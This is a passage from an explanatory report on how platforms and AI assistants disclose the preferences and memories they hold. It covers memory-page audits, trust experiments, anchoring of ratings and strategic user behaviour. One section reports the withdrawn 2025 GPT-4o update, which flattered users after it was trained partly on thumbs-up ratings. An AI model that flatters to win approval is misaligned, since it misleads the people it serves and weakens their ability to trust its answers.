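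A user might still be satisfied if she could see everything an assistant had stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users can. In June and July 2026, they used free accounts with five assistants: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as diet, income and medical conditions, and worked these into ordinary conversations, for instance about drafting an email. They never asked the assistant to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats, left the stored memory in place and looked for the details in three ways.

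| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details given when asked "What do you remember about me?" | Details given when asked about each one by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

Jarin and colleagues found that the assistants' visible pages showed 21% of the details on average, while specific questions drew out 42%. A user who relied on the page would therefore have seen about half of what she could have found by asking. The paper reports that the pages reveal about 20% less than the assistants store, but the difference is about 21 percentage points, which is much larger in relative terms. Claude had the smallest gap, since its page showed as many details as the questions revealed. A ChatGPT user would also have needed to ask more than once, because ChatGPT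 gave the right detail in only 35% of its answers to specific questions.

Some of the hidden details may have come from the deleted chats rather than a separate memory. Forty-eight hours after the researchers deleted both chats and memories, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers to specific questions, and OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems. Either way, the assistant could use information the user couldn't see. The exact percentages are less certain because they rest on two invented people and OpenAI was changing ChatGPT's memory during those months. Most of the 83 details were facts about a person's life, so the audit gives little evidence about how fully the pages show inferred preferences.

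### Preferences built into the chatbot

A user who deletes every memory still gets a chatbot shaped in training by other people's preferences, which no settings page lists. Users could find out little in advance about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It did not explain the role of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings until a week after release.

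Before launch, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials with a small share of users suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI had relied on short-term approval both as one of the signals in training and as a reason to launch the model. Neither the ratings nor the trials showed whether people would still value the flattering answers after thinking about them. A truthful notice such as "We trained this version partly on thumbs-up ratings" would have given users a reason to be wary of praise.

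Companies do publish long documents about how their chatbots should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published two months before the update, already told models not to flatter users. Someone who had read it would have expected the updated model not to flatter her, but it did. The document describes what OpenAI wants from its models, which may differ from what a reward model has learned to score highly. It is still useful because it gives outsiders a standard for calling flattery a fault.

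Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to naming a version of a preference, because it makes considered preference an explicit aim. It asks Claude not to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it treats reliance on Claude as more acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. But neither company's document tells users whose judgements were used to train a particular model, how soon after reading an answer those people judged it, or how much weight those judgements had relative to other signals. Without these facts, users can't tell how closely the training matched the stated aim.

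### Checking explanations against the facts

Researchers had found gaps in platforms' explanations well before assistants had memory pages. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) placed their own ads on Facebook, so they knew exactly whom each ad targeted. They compared the targeting with the answers Facebook gave users who clicked "Why am I seeing this?" Apart from basics such as age and location, the explanations included at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen, usually the most common one. An advertiser who targeted people interested in an illness could therefore add a very common attribute, such as owning a smartphone, and Facebook would give users a true explanation that included the smartphone but left out the illness, which they most needed to know about.

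A feed is harder to check because nobody outside the company knows the real reason for a recommendation. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts on TikTok, so they knew everything each account had done. Some of TikTok's explanations cited actions that the accounts had never taken, such as commenting on similar videos. This method can only prove an explanation false, because an account that has liked similar videos may still have received a clip for another reason.

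Facebook and TikTok may have changed their explanations since these findings. The memory audits of 2026 are newer, but they test whether a list is complete and whether its entries match what users wrote, not what drives an answer. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Your Algorithm. Researchers could run one with automated accounts that watch videos on one topic to the end but mark them "not interested", then check whether Instagram lists the topic as an interest.

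Users can only partly judge what a system tells them about their preferences. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American adults with Facebook accounts in September and October 2018 and directed them to the page where Facebook listed their interests and traits for advertisers. Any user could find the page, but 74% had not known the list existed. After seeing their own, 59% said it reflected their real interests very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. About half (51%) were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled it. Pew let respondents decide what counted as a real interest, so the answers don't show which sense of "preference" the labels matched.

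## What being told does to trust and expectations

Suppose our viewer's platform adds the line "We rank clips by how long we expect you to watch" and then asks users how much they trust the feed. The average rating drops. Users may have trusted the feed too much before, so the drop doesn't show that the disclosure failed.

### Measuring whether trust is deserved

Say users like 70% of the clips the platform picks for them. Before the disclosure they expected to like 90%, and afterwards they expect to like 75%. Their trust has fallen, but their expectations are more accurate:

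error in expectation = difference between the share they expect to like and the share they do like

The error has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. The hypothetical cases below show why a trust rating should be paired with this second measurement. Users like 70% of the clips in every case.

| Expected before | Expected after | Trust | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Falls | 20 points | 5 points |
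| 90% | 40% | Falls | 20 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 65% | Rises | 20 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 90% | Rises | 0 points | 20 points |

A disclosure can also correct users' expectations without changing average trust. Suppose every user likes 70% of clips, but half expect to like 90% and the other half expect 50%. The average expectation is right, but each user is wrong by 20 points. A disclosure that moved everyone to 70% would remove all of this error, yet a study that measured only average trust would find no effect.

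Users also need to know which picks to trust. If our viewer likes 95% of the recipes and 45% of the football clips, and the feed contains equal numbers of each, she likes 70% overall. If she expects to like 70% of both, she has the right average but doesn't know which clips to skip. Researchers can test whether people know which picks to trust by comparing each person's rating of a system with how well it performs for that person, or by counting how often people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

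None of this is difficult to measure. A platform could ask users how many of the next ten clips they expect to like, then ask how many they liked. But experiments on disclosure have mostly recorded trust or comfort on a rating scale, with no actual rate to compare the ratings with.

A disclosure can upset users while making their understanding more accurate. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes research by Eslami and colleagues from a time when most Facebook users didn't know that their news feeds left out some of their friends' posts. Users were surprised and sometimes angry when the researchers showed them the missing posts. A survey of their mood that afternoon would have made the disclosure look like a failure, even though they had learned something true and important about the feed.

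### Explaining a disappointing result

The Facebook users were upset because the feed wasn't what they had expected. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested whether an explanation helps in that situation. The experiment compared three amounts of explanation in an online course where students marked one another's work and an algorithm calculated the grades. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that 103 students took part.

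Kizilcec found that students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also received an explanation of the grading procedure. Adding information about the outcome itself reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust. Kizilcec relates this to a theory that people rely on quick impressions until something gives them a reason to think harder.

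The experiment had a precedent in a class Kizilcec took as a student. According to WARC, the professor told the class in 2014 how an algorithm would correct for differences between the teaching assistants who marked their papers, and received many complaints.

An explanation that restores trust after a disappointing result is good only if the result was sound, so this finding doesn't show that a medium amount of explanation is always right. A student whose classmates marked her unfairly ought to distrust her grade, and an explanation that restores her trust does her a disservice. The same could happen to our viewer, who taps "not interested" on gossip, sees more gossip the next night and begins to doubt the feed. A friendly note that "we consider many signals, including your feedback" might settle her doubts while the feed keeps showing her gossip.

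### Explanations that expose mistakes

Springer and Whittaker studied what happens when an explanation reveals a system's errors to users. Their E-meter is a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only a gauge with the overall score. The other also coloured each word green, orange or red according to its effect on the score. Both versions used the same simple model, which adds up weights for 600 words and was typically wrong by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

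The first study analysed data from 74 people recruited online, who used both versions to write about an emotional experience from the past week. After watching a short animation of each version beforehand, they expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate for them (4.57 against 4.24, p = 0.022). One participant explained that seeing how the meter reached its answer made it seem more reliable. After using both, half preferred the coloured version and half the plain gauge (37 each), and their trust in the two didn't differ.

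The same model produced both sets of scores, so people were wrong to expect a difference in accuracy. They took the colours, which showed how the model worked, as evidence that it worked well. The overall advantage disappeared after people used the system.

The even split also hid opposite reactions. Some people valued the colours because they could see what the meter was doing, while others lost faith in it for the same reason. One had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and the meter marked the word as unimportant. Of those who preferred the plain gauge, 24% said they preferred it because it took the whole context of their writing into account, which it did not. With fewer details to look at, they had imagined that the system was more sophisticated than it was.

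In a second study, with twelve students, accurate details also looked like mistakes. The meter coloured the word "I" as slightly negative, which several students took for an error, though earlier research does link frequent use of "I" with low mood. Students also counted the green words and expected a positive score if they outnumbered the red ones. This reading is natural but wrong, because the model weights some words much more than others, as one student worked out after some thought. For example, with invented weights, four green words at +2 and one red word at −10 add up to −2.

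Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, in which a system gives a simple account first and more detail to people who want it. They suggest that early feedback could even hide possible errors while users form a working idea of the system. This would be more comfortable, but in their own results, the people who saw less also credited the meter with abilities it lacked. If a platform shows our viewer only one line, it should be the one that most changes what she expects. "We rank clips by how long we expect you to watch" is short enough to come first, and the full list of predictions behind the ranking can wait until she asks.

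Even a small admission can lower trust. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people eight film recommendations each. Half the recommendations came with an explanation that listed only attractive features, and half with one that also mentioned a mild drawback, such as violence or a slow pace.

| Average rating (1–5) | Only good points | One drawback added |
|---|---|---|
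| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Understanding why the film was recommended | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Enough information to judge the film | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The last row is odd because people who learned about a drawback had been told something useful about the film. The drawback always came at the end, after "however", and several participants said this left a bad impression. Participants may also have known some of the films already. The researchers measured trust by asking people whether they doubted that the system would recommend films they would like. This is close to asking what they expected, but nobody received real recommendations, so we can't tell whether 3.31 or 2.99 was nearer the truth. A streaming service that chose its wording by these ratings would leave out the warning about violence, which some customers need.

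### Reassurance without information

The explanations in the film experiment told participants that a film's features "match movies you've watched before", but the researchers had no viewing histories and showed everyone the same generic text. Participants still tended to agree that they understood why a film had been recommended, with an average rating of 3.80 out of 5 when the text was wholly positive. They may have been less critical because the researchers had asked them to judge the style of the explanations and not the match with their tastes. Even so, the rating shows that a feeling of understanding is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

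Springer and Whittaker describe earlier research with similar results. People judged a system's random output to be moderately accurate, and users were more satisfied with a feed when they had placebo controls, which had no effect on it. In another experiment, animations that simulated transparency made people overconfident in systems that made errors.

A more recent experiment, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), used a display with real content. Eighty people each wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. The researchers had found directions in the model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity. They scored each chatbot by how far the user's instructions moved the model along each direction. One group saw the scores in a circular chart before chatting, and the other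 saw only definitions of the traits.

Afterwards, the people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = .042). The gap was 0.46 standard deviations (d), a small to medium effect. Those who had seen the chart rated it very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to see it again (6.05). But they were no more confident than the other group that they could predict unintended behaviour.

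The evidence that the chart raised trust is weaker than it looks. The group that saw the chart had already given slightly higher trust ratings before seeing it. That early gap could easily be chance, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed. The p-value of .042 is also only just below the usual threshold, and it comes from one of several comparisons.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling. Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, and their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less flattery, than the scores indicated. If the scores were right, participants who saw them learned that their chatbot was less honest and more flattering than they had thought, which is a reason to trust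 it less. Yet their trust was, if anything, higher. Being shown the scores may have reassured them, regardless of what the scores were.

This reading also calls for caution. The scores came from the model's internal numbers, not from what the chatbot said, and they matched the instructions poorly for some traits, especially making things up. Karny and colleagues also warn that their method of converting people's predictions to the same scale as the scores may have exaggerated the errors. Participants made their predictions only once, before the chart appeared, so the experiment can't show whether the chart made their expectations more accurate. It apparently did for one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise it, and then received false information.

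The chart described a chatbot's traits, not a user's preferences, so this is indirect evidence about our viewer. But people also liked the TalkTuner dashboard. A platform could easily mistake enjoyment of these displays for calibrated trust.

### Comfort with what a system has inferred

Seeing a description of oneself is more personal than seeing a chatbot's traits. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted the software that Shaikh and colleagues had built to write propositions about computer users, and ran it on the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. Each person judged about twelve inferences, half that had caught their attention and half that the software rated as most sensitive.

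Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate. They were more curious than upset, with an average comfort of about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended on whether an inference felt intrusive and whether it came as a surprise:

| How the inference felt | Number of inferences | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
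| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Surprise and intrusiveness each predicted lower comfort in a statistical model that included both (−1.41 and −1.63, respectively). This suggests that intrusive inferences bother people less when they expect them, so a platform could prevent some of the discomfort by telling people early what it can infer. But the evidence is only suggestive because nobody varied surprise experimentally, and the 12 unsurprising inferences may have been milder.

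When an inference was both intrusive and surprising, people objected more to how the system could have made it than to what it revealed. Fifteen of the 18 raised this concern in some form. Showing where each entry in a profile came from would at least answer the question of how it was inferred.

Some of the discomfort came from errors. Like the ChatGPT user who had asked about Nirvana, one participant found that the system had turned a single request into a lasting claim about her. She wanted to be able to reply that she had "only asked you one time". Other inferences were accurate but unwelcome. People rated 166 inferences as accurate, but didn't think it was useful for the system to know 23 of them. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

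People also cared about who would use an inference. Average comfort with the same inference was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside services used it to take actions on the person's behalf. A page that lists a system's inferences without saying what they are for therefore leaves out something that strongly affects how people feel about them.

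The study has no comparison group. Its inferences came from the researchers' software, so they don't show what ChatGPT itself had inferred about anyone. People who volunteer to have software analyse their chat history may also be less bothered by such analysis than most people.

People reacted less favorably in a much larger experiment, reported in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026). The 465 participants installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, location and a few of their photos. Language models then produced five inferences about each person, on subjects such as income, health, relationships and religion. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate.

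People were somewhat more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.263), so other things mattered too. Among people who were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, 65.3% said the information was sensitive or private.

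As a measure of success, comfort has the same weakness as trust, because people can be comfortable with a mistake. Some participants didn't mind an inference that overestimated their income, and one was happy to be taken for someone more prestigious. People may respond to a preference profile in the same way. If the platform tells our viewer that she loves documentaries, she may like the label and not correct it, even though she has never finished one.

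After seeing what the app had inferred, people were less willing to let apps use each of the four kinds of data, especially photos. Willingness fell most among people who had received accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable. 52% said they would change which permissions they gave to apps in future, and 14% of participants said they now better understood what others could infer from their data.

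This change in trust may well be justified. Radway and colleagues argue that large companies could infer more than their small prototype did, so people who had thought their data revealed little were too trusting before. But the experiment compared the same people before and after they saw the inferences, with no control group that went through the procedure without seeing any. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought it was expected of them. Participants who said they would refuse a permission may also not follow through.

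The two studies reached different results partly because they asked about different recipients of data. Radway and colleagues asked about sharing data with a social media company, while participants in Monteiro and colleagues' smaller study were reacting to a service they had chosen and used often. Those participants also became much less comfortable when the recipient was someone other than that service.

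### Trust that grows without any disclosure

A comparison group matters because trust changes even when nobody is told anything. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, some received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and some received nothing. Participants learned which kind they had used only after the study was over, so the experiment tested personalisation, not disclosure.

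As the days passed, people in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it, even when it kept no memory from one day to the next. A company that added a disclosure on Monday and found higher trust on Friday could easily credit the disclosure for an increase that came from familiarity.

Personalisation itself had little effect. It didn't change how close people felt to the chatbot, how creepy they found it or how much they regretted sharing information. The clearest difference in trust came on the first day, when people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice (d = −0.35 with conversation summaries and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice from a system that already seems to know you can feel presumptuous. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot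 in the summaries group had instructions to personalise but no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers note that the different instructions may account for the effect.

The experiment also directly tested for misplaced trust. At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and people decided which to accept. Personalisation didn't lead them to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17). This would count as better-placed trust if the result held up, but it was exploratory.

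People could tell without a notice that the personalised chatbots had information about them, so a notice disclosing only that a model existed would have told many of them little. It was harder for them to find out how the system used that information. The chatbots also worked from facts that people had stated and were instructed not to speculate further, so the results may not apply to systems that infer what people want.

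### When expectations become more accurate

The best evidence that an explanation can improve expectations of a preference model is also some of the oldest. In *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) studied a system that recommends artworks based on their characteristics. When people saw why the system had recommended a work, they accepted more of its recommendations but didn't trust it more. These results are compatible, since someone who reads "Because you like interiors" learns what is in a painting, and that may be enough to make her want to see it, whatever she thinks of the recommender.

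A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), compared how good people thought the system was with how good it was for them. It measured actual performance by recall, the share of suitable works that the system finds. Opinion and performance were related only among people who saw the reasons for the system's recommendations. The invented ratings below show how this could happen without any change in average trust.

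| Suitable works the system finds for this person | Her rating without reasons (1–7) | Her rating with reasons (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 40% | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| **Average rating** | **4.75** | **4.75** |

When the system gives reasons, people know whether it serves them well or badly. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that the reasons had no effect. The finding needs some caution, because a relationship that appears in one group but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The art recommender was also much simpler than today's feeds. A person can quickly check whether a painting is an interior, but our viewer would need much longer to check whether her feed serves her considered preferences.

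Understanding a system doesn't consistently raise or lower people's trust in it. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* describes an experiment in which 199 people used different explanations to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interactive explanations and explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings both improved understanding, and the interactive ones worked better but took longer. Participants' trust in the decisions didn't depend on which explanation they had seen or on how well they understood the algorithm.

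Trust seems to depend more on how an explanation compares with what people already believed and on what it makes them notice. The experiments suggest four typical cases, each of which can mislead a company that looks only at trust.

| What the disclosure does | Usual effect on trust | When that effect is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for a disappointing result | Restores some of it | The result really was bad |
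| Draws attention to errors or drawbacks | Lowers it | The errors are rare, or only look like errors |
| Shows that the company is willing to explain | May raise it | The explanation contains little, or contains bad news |
| Explains a system that is behaving as people expect | Little change | The system has a fault they haven't noticed |

Our viewer belongs in the last row while she believes her "not interested" taps are working. If she learned from a notice that the taps mostly help predict her watch time, she would move to the second row, and her trust should fall.

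### Telling people only which version a model captures

In these experiments, Kizilcec varied the amount of explanation, Springer and Whittaker varied the level of detail, and Ahmad and colleagues varied whether the explanation included a drawback. None varied only which version of a preference people were told about, so the results can't show whether "these scores estimate how long you will watch" gives users more accurate expectations than "these scores estimate what you like".

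The two news recommenders built by Khambatta and colleagues would suit such an experiment. Suppose everyone receives articles from the recommender fitted to actual preferences, and half first see the label "chosen to match what you feel like reading, not what you would ideally read". Before reading, everyone predicts on a seven-point scale how much they will enjoy each article and how much better off it will leave them. The predictions below are invented, but the actual averages come from the original study.

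| | Predicted without the label | Predicted with the label | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.02 |
| Feeling better off | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.20 |
| **Average error** | **0.41** | **0.06** | |

The label raises one expectation and lowers the other, making both more accurate. The average of the two predictions barely changes, from 3.8 to 3.65, so a single question about trust would show almost none of this. Experimenters would have to ask about each purpose separately.

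The study would also need a third group, who see an equally long label that gives no information about the target, such as "our software chose this article for you from a large collection". If their expectations changed as much as those of readers with the informative label, the cause would be seeing a label rather than the information in it. All the groups would also have to get their articles from the same recommender. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether readers were responding to the labels or to the articles.

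## What being told does to users' preferences and behaviour

Suppose our viewer reads "We rank clips by how long we expect you to watch" and starts closing gossip clips after a few seconds. The platform records shorter viewing times and lowers her gossip score. Her taste hasn't changed, but her viewing data has, because she now knows how the platform uses it. Designers rarely allow for this. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that recommenders typically rely on the assumption that a person's reaction to an item depends only on the item, not on the algorithm that picked it.

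Disclosure can alter the data in three ways. Users may rate things closer to a prediction they have seen, come to see themselves as a label describes them, or deliberately change what they do to change their feed.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Anchoring is the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested for it in *Is seeing believing?* by asking people to re-rate films they had rated before. People were highly consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move in that direction. But people were rating from memory, so the prediction may have filled a gap in what they remembered.

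*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) removed the role of memory by having people rate things they had only just seen. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw what looked like a system's prediction of their own rating, but the researchers had made it up and always set it to either 1.5 or 4.5.

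| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching but before rating | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, with a warning that the system was new and its prediction tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. The timing of the prediction made no significant difference, so seeing it probably affected how people chose a rating more than how much they enjoyed the episode.

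The last row is relevant to the fifth level of disclosure, telling users how sure the model is. With the warning, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to measure precisely how much a warning helps, but a warning is easy to add to a prediction.

The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new people. Some saw its real prediction for a programme, and others saw the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings were 0.40 above the real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of shift. This relationship varied a lot from person to person, and for some it was absent or reversed.

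Suppose our viewer would give a clip 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the platform tells her it expects a 5. With a pull of 0.35:

reported rating = 3 + 0.35 × (5 − 3) = 3.7

The platform compares its prediction with her rating and records an error of 1.3, but the real error is 2, so the error looks about a third smaller than it is. (The joke experiment only tested shifts of up to 1.5 points, so applying its result to a shift of 2 extrapolates slightly.) If the platform used these errors to tell users how sure it was, it would overstate its confidence.

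The mistake may not last. If the platform accepts her 3.7 and predicts it for the next clip of the same kind, she will report about 3.2, and about 3.1 for the one after that. But if it keeps showing her a 5, perhaps to promote those clips, she will keep reporting 3.7. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues warn that anchoring makes this kind of manipulation possible. Through pooling, the inflated ratings can also affect other people's feeds.

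*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correcting the ratings afterwards "very problematic", most likely because the size of the bias differs so much between users and between items. It recommends avoiding the bias when the system collects the rating, and found that some displays produce less of it than others. The obvious way to avoid it is to ask for the rating first and show the prediction afterwards, so that the platform gets a rating the prediction hasn't influenced and the user still sees the prediction.

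These experiments only concern ratings. Many feeds show no predicted stars and learn mostly from watch time, and the experiments don't show whether a prediction changes how long people watch. They do suggest that platforms should be careful with surveys, because a badge that reads "95% match" above the question "Was this worth your time?" will influence the answer.

### Living up to a label

Unlike a predicted rating, which is about one clip, a label such as "environmentally conscious" is about the person and may change how she sees herself. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied this in *An Audience of One* using behaviourally targeted ads, which advertisers choose based on what someone has done online. Such an ad can act as a label even if it doesn't contain one, because, as the researchers explain in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, it amounts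 to a marketer telling you what sort of person you are. They compare it to a classic study in which people who had donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone had called them charitable.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments. After browsing the web for ten minutes, 188 students all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected characteristics such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say the ad implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. In another experiment, people who believed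 that an ad for a green product reflected their behaviour saw themselves as greener and were more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause.

The effect did not appear in two situations. Students who thought the ad reflected their age and gender were no keener on the voucher than students who had heard nothing about targeting, and ads for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in outdoor activities. Apparently, people have to think the label is based on their own behaviour and find it believable. The label doesn't actually have to be based on their behaviour, since the restaurant ad had nothing to do with anyone's browsing.

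A preference profile easily meets both conditions. Our viewer has opened two language lessons, so "You enjoy learning languages" is believable, and reading that may lead her to open a third. The platform's new data would then support the label, partly because the platform showed it to her. She might be glad of that, given what she wants on Sundays. "You love celebrity gossip" is just as believable, and it could make her see a midnight habit as part of her character.

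Careful wording may reduce the risk without removing it. The students inferred something about themselves from the restaurant ad, even though it didn't describe them directly. Our viewer could do the same with "You watched nine gossip clips to the end last week", although that sentence at least leaves the conclusion to her.

There is less evidence about unflattering labels. In a master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) ran an experiment with 120 people on ads that point to a person's shortcomings, such as ads for weight-loss products. The results gave some support to the idea that such ads can temporarily change how people see themselves, but did not support Petro's proposed explanation that personalised ads make people feel they have an audience.

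Petro also draws on interview research that casts doubt on whether users will correct their profiles. In a 2018 study by Eslami and colleagues, people looked at interests that an advertising system had wrongly assigned to them, and many searched for reasons why the entries might be right. Hautea and colleagues found in 2020 that people often attributed a surprising inference to something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it. The argument from error correction assumes that users who see a mistake will recognise it, but some apparently trust the profile over their own memory.

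### Acting on a disclosed signal

Cen and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when a system tells people which behaviour it learns from. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to their likes and dislikes, a second group read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song, and a third received no new information. The player in fact chose every song at random, so differences in how the algorithm selected songs can't explain the results.

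People who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, about three more than the control group, which received no new information. People who had read about listening time used them on 6.4 songs, about three fewer than the control group.

The effect on listening time was much less clear. Someone who knows that listening time counts could stay longer on songs she wants more of and leave the others sooner. Some results pointed this way, but they weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On average, people listened for about as long as before.

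This should worry a platform that plans to tell our viewer it ranks by watch time. Once she knows, she may well stop using the "not interested" button. That is sensible if the button hardly affects the ranking, but her taps are the platform's only record of what she has asked for. Meanwhile, her watch time may still reflect her impulses, because knowing that it counts doesn't make gossip easier to turn off.

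Cen and colleagues' experiment suggests that people were partly trying to shape their recommendations, not just doing what the instructions seemed to ask for. The researchers also told half of the participants, chosen at random, that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song, although the instructions hadn't told them to do any of this. The researchers also note that the group told about listening time cut back on likes, which its instructions never mentioned.

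If people were trying to influence what the app recommended, those who stood to gain recommendations should have responded more strongly to being told which signals counted, but the experiment found no strong evidence that they did. Some of the response may therefore have been compliance, or habits from other music apps.

Many participants said they do similar things elsewhere. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others hold back likes to avoid getting too many similar songs, or open embarrassing pages in a private window. Cen and colleagues estimated that about 47% of participants clearly described such tactics. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its totals varied widely over ten attempts.

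Once people use a like to mean "send me more of these", it is no longer a good measure of whether they enjoyed the song. This could be an improvement for a platform that wants expressed preferences, but the platform may misread the likes if it still treats them as signs of enjoyment. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm, sees more likes and concludes that users prefer it, when users are clicking to steer it towards something else. If the platform also changed its disclosure during the test, it couldn't tell whether the algorithm or the disclosure had caused the increase.

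### How long a user has to hold out

If the feed learns only from what she watches, our viewer can still steer it by refusing to watch gossip. Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. Like the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the theory divides the user into a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to maximise the time she spends. It starts with a guess about what kind of user she is and updates it from what she opens and refuses.

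The items are either gossip or language lessons. Gossip keeps everyone watching for longer, but our viewer gets more out of language lessons. Other users really prefer gossip, and the theory's central result applies when there are enough of them for the algorithm to show gossip by default.

Say a lesson is worth 10 to her and a gossip clip is worth 8. If she refuses the first gossip clip, she loses 8. The algorithm concludes that she isn't a gossip lover and switches to lessons, and from then on she gains 2 on every item. She breaks even after four lessons, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five items ahead, counting the one she refused. Shirali's general formula is:

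critical horizon = value of a lesson / (value of a lesson − value of gossip) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

A user who looks further ahead than this will hold out and get the feed she wants. A user who doesn't will watch gossip indefinitely, and the algorithm will keep offering it. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. If gossip were worth 9, she would have to look ten items ahead, and if it were worth 2, little more than one.

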